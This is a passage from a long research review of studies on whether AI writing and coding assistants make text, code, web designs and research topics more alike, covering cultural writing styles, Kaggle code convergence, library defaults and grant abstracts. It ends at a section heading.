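The assistant saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper still concludes that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure divides a person's writing speed, including their own typing, by the number of suggestions they accepted, so people who accept more suggestions will tend to score lower even if each one saves them as much time.

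The paper also reports that Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This is weak evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well. The significance test treated 100 random resamples of the same tasks as 100 new observations. The gap is about four percentage points, and the variation among the resamples implies a standard error of about six.

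### Telling the two groups apart

The average embedding similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Similarity also rose within each country, but by less, which means that the two groups' centres moved closer together.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, warn that such scores can reflect the length of texts rather than their content. That is unlikely here, because the essays in all four groups were about equally long. Liu and Shu also rated none of the one-off comparisons that used commercial embedding services as at risk of this.

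To find out which group's writing moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Assistance brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small. Part of the difference may come from the Indians accepting more of the suggested text, rather than from a Western slant in the suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance is itself a cultural difference and makes the effect on Indian writing larger in practice.

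Agarwal and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess a writer's country from an essay's embedding. The classifiers were right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. Unlike the researchers in the rewriting study, they trained a separate classifier on the assisted essays, so their result is better evidence that some clues to the writer's background were lost, though most survived.

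### Borrowed subjects and borrowed style

An Indian writer's essay can become more American because the writer picks a Western subject or describes an Indian subject in a more Western way.

There is little evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without it. The share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same (13.9% with AI and 12.5% without). According to the paper, the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without AI to 44% with it, or 16 people out of 36. But the paper's list of choices shows 23 people out of 36, or 64%. The 16 seems to be a count of different names instead of people, since five participants chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam. Going by the list, Indian figures were more common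 with AI than without it.

The descriptions seem to have changed more. One participant who wrote without AI described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who used the assistant, praised the dish for its "rich flavors and spices", which Agarwal and colleagues see as the way an outsider would describe Indian food. However, the two essays are by different people, and the researchers picked them as illustrations. Another of their examples is less clear-cut. This assisted essay about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, describes prayers and the offering of a ritual dish in some detail.

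They tried three ways to separate style from subject:

- They repeated the classification using small random parts of each embedding, on the theory that these would not capture particular foods or festivals. Assisted essays were still harder to classify. This is weak evidence, because an embedding usually spreads information about a text's subject across many of its numbers.
- They classified only the emails, which did not ask about food, celebrities or festivals. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, when always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time.
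- They ran a grammar checker, in case the assistant had simply corrected the Indians' English. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant.

The emails are the best evidence of a change in style, although only 65 were written with the assistant. A change in content could also make the writers' country harder to guess, even if their style stayed the same. For example, writers might have replaced a cousin's wedding with a vague family matter that the assistant suggested.

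### Drafts that match the writer's culture

No later study has repeated the whole experiment. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for 149 Indians and Americans, and again found that Indians relied more on the suggestions (44% of their text, compared with 18%). Every participant had the assistant, so the study could not test whether AI made the two groups' writing more alike.

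In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them when writing alone. The table shows how the count changed with each draft.

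| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts in the style of the other culture changed a group's average a lot, while drafts in the style of the writers' own culture barely changed it. This was true for both Indian and American writers, so the effect does not depend on the model being Western or on people writing in a second language.

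This is mostly because people kept the draft. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from it. The researchers had also chosen drafts that contrasted strongly, and they excluded anyone who did not open both, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese.

A culturally matched draft can preserve the difference between two countries while removing differences among writers within each one. Everyone in a country who faced the same situation saw the same draft. In the main statistical model, each additional sign of indirectness in a person's unaided email lowered the change in that count by 0.93 when the person later wrote with a draft. A writer who used ten more signs than a colleague when working alone would therefore use only 0.7 more with a draft. Some of this narrowing would happen without AI, because a single email is a noisy measure of a person's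 style.

### Prompts and local models

Telling a model which culture to follow sometimes brings its answers closer to that culture. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, a prompt to respond as someone from India cut GPT-5's distance from India from 187 to 128. The equivalent prompt for Japan cut DeepSeek's distance from Japan from 252 to 98, but GPT-5's only from 255 to 253. The language of the request also matters. When Sakai and colleagues asked three models for emails, they found 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words with Japanese requests and 7.8 with English ones.

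*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a prompt could protect a writer's existing style. Five small open models edited texts containing expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When asked to make a text more professional, the models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary, changing "Kindly do the needful", for example, to "Please complete the task".

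Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by only 29%. The models sometimes kept a word such as "kindly" but lost the deference it had expressed. The study relied on automatic counts and had no readers from the countries concerned.

There is less evidence on local models. *From remembering to shaping* (2026) reports that a model tuned on local heritage did better than the general model it was based on, but the task was designing objects in virtual reality, not writing. Developing a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will fit the local culture either, as DeepSeek's cultural distance from China shows.

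Another approach is to warn the user. Before participants wrote, Gao and colleagues showed some of them a chart of values attributed to the AI. In the group that saw only this chart, the AI-written share of the text fell from 36% to 24%, and the essays were less alike. Two other groups also answered questions about their own values before writing. Their essays were no more varied than those of people who had no warning, so the benefit may depend on how the warning is presented.

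### Favoured words in 34 languages

If people accept a model's default in their daily work, its preferences should appear in published text. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for them in online news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, asked it to continue them, and compared the results with the real second halves. Each word received a score:

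score = log( share of the model's continuations with the word / share of the real ones with it )

"Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English continuations and 16 of the real ones, which gives a score of about 5.75. Words with similar meanings also scored highly in unrelated languages. Verbs for emphasising or highlighting were among the 200 highest-scoring words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance or priority were in 20.

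Juzek then took the 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language and compared their frequency in 2020–2021 with that in 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, compared with a 4.5% fall for words that the model and people had used equally often. The changes ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian.

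AI is a plausible cause but not the only one. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this because the collection doesn't record which site each sentence came from. Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, though more slowly.

GPT-4.1-mini dates from 2025, so it might also favour certain words because journalists had already begun to use them more. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked English words in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking from Google's Gemini was much less similar (0.46), so the lists partly reflect OpenAI's models rather than AI in general.

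The rise is also limited to a small set of words, and was 9.9% when Juzek used the top 50 words instead of the top 20. It is evidence of a shift in vocabulary but, as Juzek points out, does not mean that the languages are becoming more similar overall.

### Help for second-language writers

Some loss of distinctiveness may be worth it if assistance helps people who write in a second language be heard. They seem to want the help. The Indians in the autocomplete experiment accepted more suggestions and finished about a third faster. Juzek cites work by Kobak and others, who found that words typical of AI spread more among scientists at universities in non-English-speaking countries.

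But none of these experiments measured whether readers understood these writers better or took them more seriously, and speed and uptake do not show that. The autocomplete study may also understate the benefit, because 59 of its 60 Indian participants said they spoke English, and people who struggle to write in English could gain much more.

Whether an assistant's standard phrasing helps or harms depends on the reader and the purpose. An engineer describing a fault to a foreign customer loses little by using it, but someone writing about a family festival loses the details that made the account worth reading. An Indian manager may read "kindly" as a mark of respect, so an assistant that removes the word can make the email worse for that reader.

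The grammar check suggests that correcting grammar was not the main reason Indian and American essays became more alike. Models also changed the essays about self-driving cars much less when asked only to correct the grammar. A second-language writer can therefore get correct English and avoid much of the change by asking only for corrections, though the reversed argument in one of those essays is a reason to check them.

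## Python code on GitHub and Kaggle

Form is easier to separate from content in code than in prose, because a programmer can rename the variables and functions in a program without changing what it does. Public websites also hold dated copies of millions of programs, many from before chatbots existed. Researchers have used these records to study whether programs are becoming more alike and whether people still solve problems in different ways.

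### Names in research code

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; conference proceedings 2026) covers 22,074 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, each accompanying a research preprint from between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case ("get_user_name" rather than "getUserName") rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Names also grew longer, and single-letter variable names became rarer.

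Language models have similar naming habits. The researchers asked six models to revise people's pre-2020 solutions to programming contest problems, or to solve the problems from scratch. The models tended to use more snake_case and longer names than people had, such as "max_length" instead of "ml". The name "max_length" also became more common on GitHub.

This match is weak evidence that AI changed how people write code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were widely used, and they did not measure how much of the code came from AI. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case for function names, so programmers may have followed it more closely or used tools that enforce it. Contest code also makes the models' habits look more distinctive than they are, because contestants write under time pressure and seldom expect anyone to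 read the result. Almost any code meant for readers would have longer names.

Even if AI caused the rise in snake_case names from 41% to 50%, naming did not necessarily become less varied. If there were only two naming styles, that rise would make the split between them more even. The study sorted names into eight kinds, so the effect on variety depends on which of the others became rarer.

A small experiment provides better evidence of cause. Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, asked 12 computer science students to name parts of Java programs. Each student did three tasks: one with suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, one with suggestions they could see but had to type out themselves, and one with no suggestions. Four students did each task under each condition.

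The four students without Copilot chose at least three different names between them for more than 90% of the things to be named. With Copilot, the effective number of names was about half that of the group without it, and it was nearly as low when students had to type the suggestions. For a component that reads and writes data, all eight students who saw suggestions chose "DataSource". The other four chose "Datum", "GetAndSet", "Manipulator" and "QueryData".

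The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers made sure everyone doing a task saw the same first suggestions. Predictable names can be an improvement. One of the researchers informally reviewed the names and found that Copilot seemed to have reduced the number of very bad names as well as very good ones. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot chose "Movable". Names from the students without it ranged from "Move", which sounds like an action, to "TakesSingleStep", which includes the one-square limit.

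### Measuring form and approach in contest entries

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested whether the sameness in names extends to methods. The study covers 61,565 Python programs that 28,926 people published for 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. In a Kaggle contest, everyone gets the same data and competes to build the best predictive model, so comparing entries within a contest keeps the problem constant, which is impossible with most public writing. Burtch left out direct copies of other people's programs and, for the main comparisons, kept only each person's last entry before the deadline.

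To compare form, Burtch used TF-IDF, which counts the words, symbols and neighbouring pairs of them in each program and gives less weight to those found in many programs. To compare approach, Burtch used embeddings from Voyage code-3, a model trained to find code by what it does.

Burtch checked the two methods on 25 artificial programs, made by combining five machine-learning techniques with five sets of variable names. The table shows the average distance between pairs of these programs.

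| Pairs of programs | Distance in form | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The word counts mostly responded to names and the embeddings mostly to methods, as intended.

For the real entries, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs in the same contest. A second measure, effective rank, counts the independent ways in which a contest's programs differ. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each independent direction, then

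effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ )

This is the entropy formula for an effective number of answers, applied to directions. The rank would be 1 if all the programs differed along a single line, and 10 if they differed equally in ten independent directions. Larger contests tend to score higher, so Burtch always used random samples of 50 programs.

To compare the years before and after ChatGPT, Burtch fitted an interrupted time series, the same kind of analysis that Sourati and colleagues used for stories and abstracts:

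y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(after) + β₃(t × after)

Here t is the number of months since ChatGPT's launch, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the launch, β₂ is any sudden jump at the launch, and β₃ is the change in the trend, so the trend after the launch is β₁ + β₃.

### The spread of the number 42

The clearest change is in random seeds. A seed is the number a program starts from when it generates random numbers, and running the program again with the same seed can reproduce its results. Programmers usually don't care which number they use, and many choose 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

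Among programs that set a random seed, the share using 42 at least once rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026. It had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the launch, and it rose by 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rise as 0.92 points a month, but that figure is β₃, the change in the trend. At that rate, the share would have reached only about 81%.) In a separate sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share passed 70% in early 2026.

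To link this to AI more directly, Burtch trained a classifier to recognise comments written by language models. After allowing for who wrote a program and which contest it was for, a program with the highest possible AI score was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than one with the lowest.

A convention that programmers already liked became nearly universal. Language models seem to have spread it to people who would otherwise have typed 0, 1 or 2023.

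### Converging form, no detected convergence in approach

Burtch removed all comments and replaced every seed with the same marker so that the spread of the seed 42 wouldn't affect the broader comparison. The table gives the trends before and after the launch, and the last column shows whether the trend changed significantly.

| Measure | Level at launch | Monthly change before | Monthly change after | Significant change in trend? |
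|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, average distance | 0.777 | 0.0000 | −0.0017 | Yes |
| Form, effective rank | 33.5 | +0.05 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Approach, average distance | 0.556 | +0.0005 | −0.0002 | No |
| Approach, effective rank | 25.2 | 0.00 | +0.04 | No |

Over the three and a half years after the launch, distance in form trended down by a total of about 0.07, or 9%, a much smaller change than the one in seeds. The fall was mostly among programs that were already conventional, while the most unusual programs stayed about as unusual as before.

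Some of the convergence may have come from beginners who started using AI and submitted similar code. Burtch therefore repeated the analysis with "veterans", people who had published at least one program before ChatGPT, and compared each person's later entries with their earlier ones. The distance in form between veterans' programs and those of other contestants also fell, by 0.032 (P = 0.04), while the distance in approach hardly changed (−0.002, P = 0.92). The fall in form distance is about half of what the overall trend implies, so newcomers may account for some of the convergence, but not all of it.

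Burtch also analyzed the parts of the code separately. Variable names, library names (libraries are packages of ready-made code), function calls and the names of function settings all became more alike. The convergence in function calls came from routine work such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge significantly (P = 0.43).

Like the studies of public writing, this study had no comparison group without AI, and the contests changed over the years. When Burtch adjusted effective rank for each contest's description, size, prize and other features, it still declined for form and showed no change for approach.

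### How strong is the evidence on approach?

The average distances alone cannot show that approaches stayed varied. For approach, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the monthly trend runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006. That range includes −0.0017, the estimate for form, so approaches could have converged as quickly as form did without the study detecting it.

Effective rank gives better evidence that form and approach differ, because the intervals for form (−0.239 to −0.081) and approach (−0.019 to +0.106) do not overlap. Embeddings from another company, Cohere, also showed no convergence in approach. The result for calls to machine-learning algorithms is especially useful because it comes from word counts and does not depend on what an embedding model can detect.

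One of Burtch's other results suggests some convergence in approach. In contests where the share of programs with AI-like comments was ten percentage points higher, the distance in form was 0.017 smaller and the distance in approach was 0.009 smaller. The association with approach is weaker but statistically significant (P = 0.028). Effective rank in approach was not significantly associated with AI use.

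The validation was also easier than the real task. It showed that the embeddings can tell apart programs that use five different methods, but not that they would detect growing similarity in how contestants who use the same method prepare data or in the mistakes they make in testing. The line between form and approach is not always clear either. Library names converged as quickly as variable names, and the choice of library can determine which kinds of model a contestant can build.

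Burtch found no sign that contestants' methods converged as much as their code did. This does not show that the methods did not converge, so the "(Necessarily)" in the paper's subtitle, "AI Homogenizes Syntax, Not (Necessarily) Semantics", is appropriate.

### What people leave to the model

Burtch attributes this to people specifying some choices and leaving others to the model. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use without mentioning the random seed or how to load the data. The model fills these gaps with its usual choices, which become more common, while the choices people make themselves stay varied.

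This would explain why routine function calls converged and calls to algorithms did not. It also fits the story experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers asked a model for the idea itself and the content of their stories became more alike. However, Burtch could not see what contestants asked their assistants to do, so the explanation is an interpretation. It also does not obviously account for the numbers passed to functions, which did not converge even though few people would specify all of them in a request. Contestants may have changed these numbers themselves afterwards to improve their scores.

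Kaggle also rewards people for finding their own approach. A contestant who does the same as everyone else will get about the same score, and can soon see this in the public rankings. Someone who needs a sales report by noon has no such incentive, and may not care how the program works. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work, and wherever users think the model knows better than they do.

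People now delegate much more than the choice of a seed. They use coding agents, in which a language model reads, edits and runs a project's code by itself. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used such agents at work every day. If Burtch is right, the default choices of a few models will matter more as people hand over whole tasks.

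### Default languages and libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested the default choices of eight models from 2024 or earlier. They asked the models to write the first code for five projects that needed speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Programmers generally prefer languages such as C++ and Rust for such work. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. The models' own rankings of the best languages or libraries for a project were a poor guide to what they then used.

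The models also overused popular libraries. The researchers gave them 525 Python tasks, including 305 whose reference solutions did not use NumPy, a library for numerical work. At least one answer used NumPy for 192 of those 305. The requests told the models to use some outside library, which may have encouraged this, although the researchers found similar preferences with other wordings. Automatic tests would not correct the overuse, because code can pass whichever library it uses.

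Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the tasks required, since the reference solutions used 34. Twist and colleagues consider this small number a sign of low diversity, but how often the models used their most common libraries is more notable.

Agents working on real projects seem to behave differently. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to existing projects. The agents used a "surprisingly diverse" set of libraries and added a new one in only 1.3% of the changes, probably because they used the libraries people had already chosen. A model's own preferences should therefore matter most when someone starts a new project.

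Studies of new projects do find that models strongly favor certain tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tool. Their firm, Amplifying, which sells this kind of research to makers of programming tools, later repeated the test with newer models. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions all 55 times it picked a tool for automatically testing and releasing code, and Stripe all 21 times it picked one for payments.

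In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed with the type of project. Fable did not always choose the established tool. For connecting one kind of web project to a database, it chose Drizzle 13 times and the better-established Prisma once. Claude Opus 4.8, a closely related model, sometimes preferred Prisma. The two models' usual choices matched on 80% of the requests that Amplifying compared.

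Fable also wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This reduces reliance on particular suppliers, but the code may be much the same from one project to the next. All 16 caches (temporary data stores) that Fable wrote came with a note naming the same product, Redis, as a possible replacement.

Programmers may also choose popular tools because models are better at using them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that assistants write working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche or new ones. This gives a programmer who would prefer a less common language a practical reason not to use it, even if the model doesn't suggest a more popular one. The paper notes that other considerations, such as a program's speed, can still outweigh this advantage.

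### Default web designs

Models' default choices are easiest to see in web pages, and model developers have described them. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) says that a model asked for a web page without further guidance will nearly always choose the Inter font and purple gradients on a white background. OpenAI's *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* recommends a prompt that tells the model to avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and generic layouts.

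Anthropic attributes the sameness to training data full of safe designs, from which Claude picks the most probable. This can only be part of the explanation, because it is unlikely that nearly all the web pages in the training data were purple and white. Later training or the wording of requests must have narrowed the designs further.

Asking for something else helps, but the model may settle on a new default. Anthropic found that Claude, when told to avoid the usual fonts, often turned to one called Space Grotesk. One of the company's sample prompts recommends that font, which may have contributed. The default also changes between models. In its guide to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a "consistent default house style" of cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta or amber accents. This looks quite different from purple gradients, but everyone who accepts the default still gets a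 similar page. Neither style seems to be an average of existing websites.

The same thing can happen with a country's design traditions. Japanese websites often fit a lot of information on a page. In an example from *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models instead produced a sparse layout and justified it as a cultural preference. The paper analyses risks and does not measure how often this happens. Models are left with so many choices partly because the tools seldom ask for details. The paper reviewed six tools that build websites from plain-language requests, and only Replit asked for more detail before building when the request was very short.

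### The advantages of a common style

Some sameness in code is useful because programmers have to read and change one another's work. *Can I Touch Your Code?* (2026), an article from the National University of Singapore's computing school, describes a study by Hahn, Wang and Johnson of 1,817 JavaScript projects on GitHub. The researchers measured how much spacing, naming and other habits varied within and between the files of each project. Projects with less consistent styles made less progress, whether measured by changed lines, solved problems or accepted contributions. One would-be contributor had to ask which style to follow because some files indented lines with two spaces, some with four and others with tabs.

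Inconsistent style plausibly slows projects down, which suggests that a shared style would make code easier to contribute and review. But the evidence doesn't prove this, since a badly run project could be both untidy and slow.

Consistency within a project makes its code easier to read. Two projects can follow different rules and both be easy to read, so there is little to gain from making all code look the same. NUS Computing argues that AI may even make individual projects less consistent, because contributors use different tools that produce code in different styles.

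Evidence from real projects suggests that this problem may be limited. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code whose comments credited an AI tool with older code from the same project that was probably written by people. The differences were small on more than 50 measures, including style and complexity. Mao, Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers use AI carefully. However, their sample may favour careful developers, since many people never mention in their code that AI wrote it.

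### Shared faults

Similarity among programs becomes a risk when many of them fail for the same reason, and Kaggle contests offer a way to study this. During a contest, a public ranking scores entries on one part of the hidden data, while the final ranking uses another part. Contestants who fit their models too closely to the first part do worse on the second.

Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores dropped more, on average, when the published programs were more alike. The difference came from severe drops, which were about twice as common in the most uniform contests. The typical drop was no larger in uniform contests than in varied ones. Burtch calculated the drops using only teams that had not published code, so no program counted towards both measures.

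Similarity in approach seemed to matter somewhat more than similarity in form, but the difference was too small to be sure. The result doesn't show that AI increased the risk. Uniformity varied mostly between contests with different tasks, and changes over time accounted for only 7% of the variation in form and 3% of the variation in approach.

Even an arbitrary choice, such as 42 as the random seed, could contribute to shared errors. Contestants often set aside a random part of the data to test their models. Those who use the same function, proportions and seed get the same part, so if it happens to be unusually easy, they will all overestimate how well their models perform.

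A flaw in an outside software package also affects every project that uses it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 changes to such packages by people and coding agents. The agents chose versions with publicly known security flaws 2.46% of the time. Their changes made security worse, with a net score of −98, while people's changes improved it, with a score of +1,316. The size of these totals depends partly on how many changes each group made, but that would not explain why one is negative. The totals do not show whether the agents kept choosing the same faulty versions, as they would have to for the same flaws to appear across projects.

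Agents can also spread faults within a single project by imitating the code around them. Sun and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, an agent had to fill in missing code at a place where a known memory error could occur. The two tasks in a pair differed only in how safe similar code elsewhere in the project was. Across five recent models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

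The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web service alongside others that they did not need to use. Compared with an otherwise empty project, the share of programs that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower when the other services were insecure and 4.4 points higher when they were secure. The effect in the 20 pairs is probably stronger than in most programming work, because the agents had to use the surrounding code and the researchers chose places with similar code nearby.

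Agents that imitate the surrounding code help preserve differences between projects, so AI may not make all code alike. This may be one reason why Mao and colleagues found such small differences between AI and human code. But the agents copy mistakes along with good habits. Telling them to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap on the C and C++ tasks without closing it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so a separate review could catch many of these copied mistakes.

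## Research topics in scientific papers and grant proposals

If scientists all choose the same questions, other questions go unanswered, whereas programmers who all use the same library still end up with working programs. AI could lead scientists to the same questions by being more useful for some subjects than for others, as a large study of published papers suggests. It could also draw their proposals towards the kind of work that already gets funding, and a study of grant applications has found signs of this.

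### Papers that use AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares research that uses AI with research that does not. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

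The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to identify from titles and abstracts which papers use AI. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 on 1,320 papers that experts had labelled. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Most of the AI counted here does not write text. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, both statistical techniques much older than chatbots, and neural networks that analyse images. Language models have joined the list only in the last few years. A biologist who used a neural network to sort images of cells but wrote the paper unaided would count as an AI user, while one who had ChatGPT write up an ordinary experiment and didn't mention it would not.

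Hao and colleagues measured how much ground the papers cover with what they call knowledge extent. They gave each paper an embedding from SPECTER 2.0, a model trained on scientific literature, and drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field. If pᵢ is the embedding of one paper and c is the average of all 1,000, then

knowledge extent = the largest distance between any pᵢ and c

They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and compared the medians. The AI papers' extent was 4.63% smaller overall, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

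According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares equally large samples of papers that used AI and papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. It therefore does not mean that science has lost one topic in twenty. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so those papers could cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole, unless scientists wrote them in place of more varied work.

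Knowledge extent also depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample. But outliers alone don't explain the result, because the AI papers also had lower entropy, meaning they were more unevenly concentrated on certain problems. Some of the difference may come from the shared method, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble one another a little whatever their subject.

### Data as the likely cause

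Hao and colleagues think that research using AI concentrates on topics with plentiful data. To test this, they counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset", and compared this with the share of the topic's papers that used AI. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since 2023. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's previous citations or its priority for funding.

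The word count is a rough measure, since scientists who use AI are also likely to write about data. But data cannot fully explain why AI papers cover a narrower range. When the researchers sorted topics into ten tiers by how often papers on them mentioned data, this was still true within every tier.

If the availability of data is the main cause of this narrowing, bland text has little to do with it. A biologist who wants to train a neural network needs thousands of examples, and so picks a question that already has them. New instruments and new data might change that choice, but a chatbot with more varied answers would not. Hao and colleagues call for AI systems that help scientists observe and experiment as well as analyse existing records.

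Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe a similar pull towards questions with measurable answers. In the search for better battery materials, for example, it is easier to have AI optimise how well a material conducts ions than how easily a factory could make it. (AI developers' choice of famous mathematical problems, where a computer can check the proof, may be another case.)

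The evidence on generative AI is preliminary. Hao and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same pattern, but they warn that the results may be statistically weaker. Research that depends on language models takes time to carry out and publish, and the period was too short for them to repeat their analysis of careers.

### Citations and careers

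The second finding concerns papers that cite the same earlier work. If ten papers cite it, there are 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could also cite the other. Follow-on engagement is the share of these possible citations that exist:

follow-on engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of papers citing the original paper, and k is the number of citations among those n papers. This share was 22% lower when the original was an AI paper. For example, ten citing papers that would otherwise have cited one another nine times would do so about seven times.

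Hao and colleagues describe the citing papers as "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular topic without building on one another. A less worrying explanation is that people in many fields may cite the same useful tool, and someone who uses it to study rocks has no reason to cite someone who uses it to study tumours. This would fit the study's finding that papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics (3.46% wider) than those citing other papers.

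The researchers also found that the closest pairs of papers with no citation between them were much closer than the closest pairs with one, and they take this as a sign of overlapping work. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance in a larger group tends to be smaller anyway.

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't, and junior scientists who use it lead their first project 1.37 years earlier. AI's effect on a career is smaller than these figures suggest, because anyone who has published an AI paper counts as a user, and a scientist with fifty papers has had more chances to write one than a scientist with five.

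A fairer comparison matched people who began using AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users had 24% more citations a year, and in a similar comparison they published 10% more papers. Even a scientist who would prefer the field to stay broad still has a good reason to use AI. Doshi and Hauser described the same conflict among story writers.

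### Estimating how much of a proposal AI wrote

The study of grant applications addresses the original complaint about language models more directly. In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues looked at applications to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Funders keep rejected proposals confidential, so most research on grants covers only funded ones. Qian and colleagues obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones. They also used the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards. All the records date from 2021 to 2025.

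To learn what AI text looks like, they took abstracts from 2021 and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again. They then worked out how often each word appeared in the human sentences and in the rewritten ones. Their method treats the sentences in a new abstract as a mixture:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in AI text

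The parameter α is the share of sentences in an abstract that a language model wrote or changed. Its estimate is the value that makes the abstract's sentences most likely. The estimates were stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, with α near zero in one and around 10% to 15% in the other.

Because an abstract has few sentences, the estimate for any one grant is rough. The method also detects only wording, so it would miss a scientist who took an idea from a chatbot and described it in their own words.

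### Proposals closer to recently funded work

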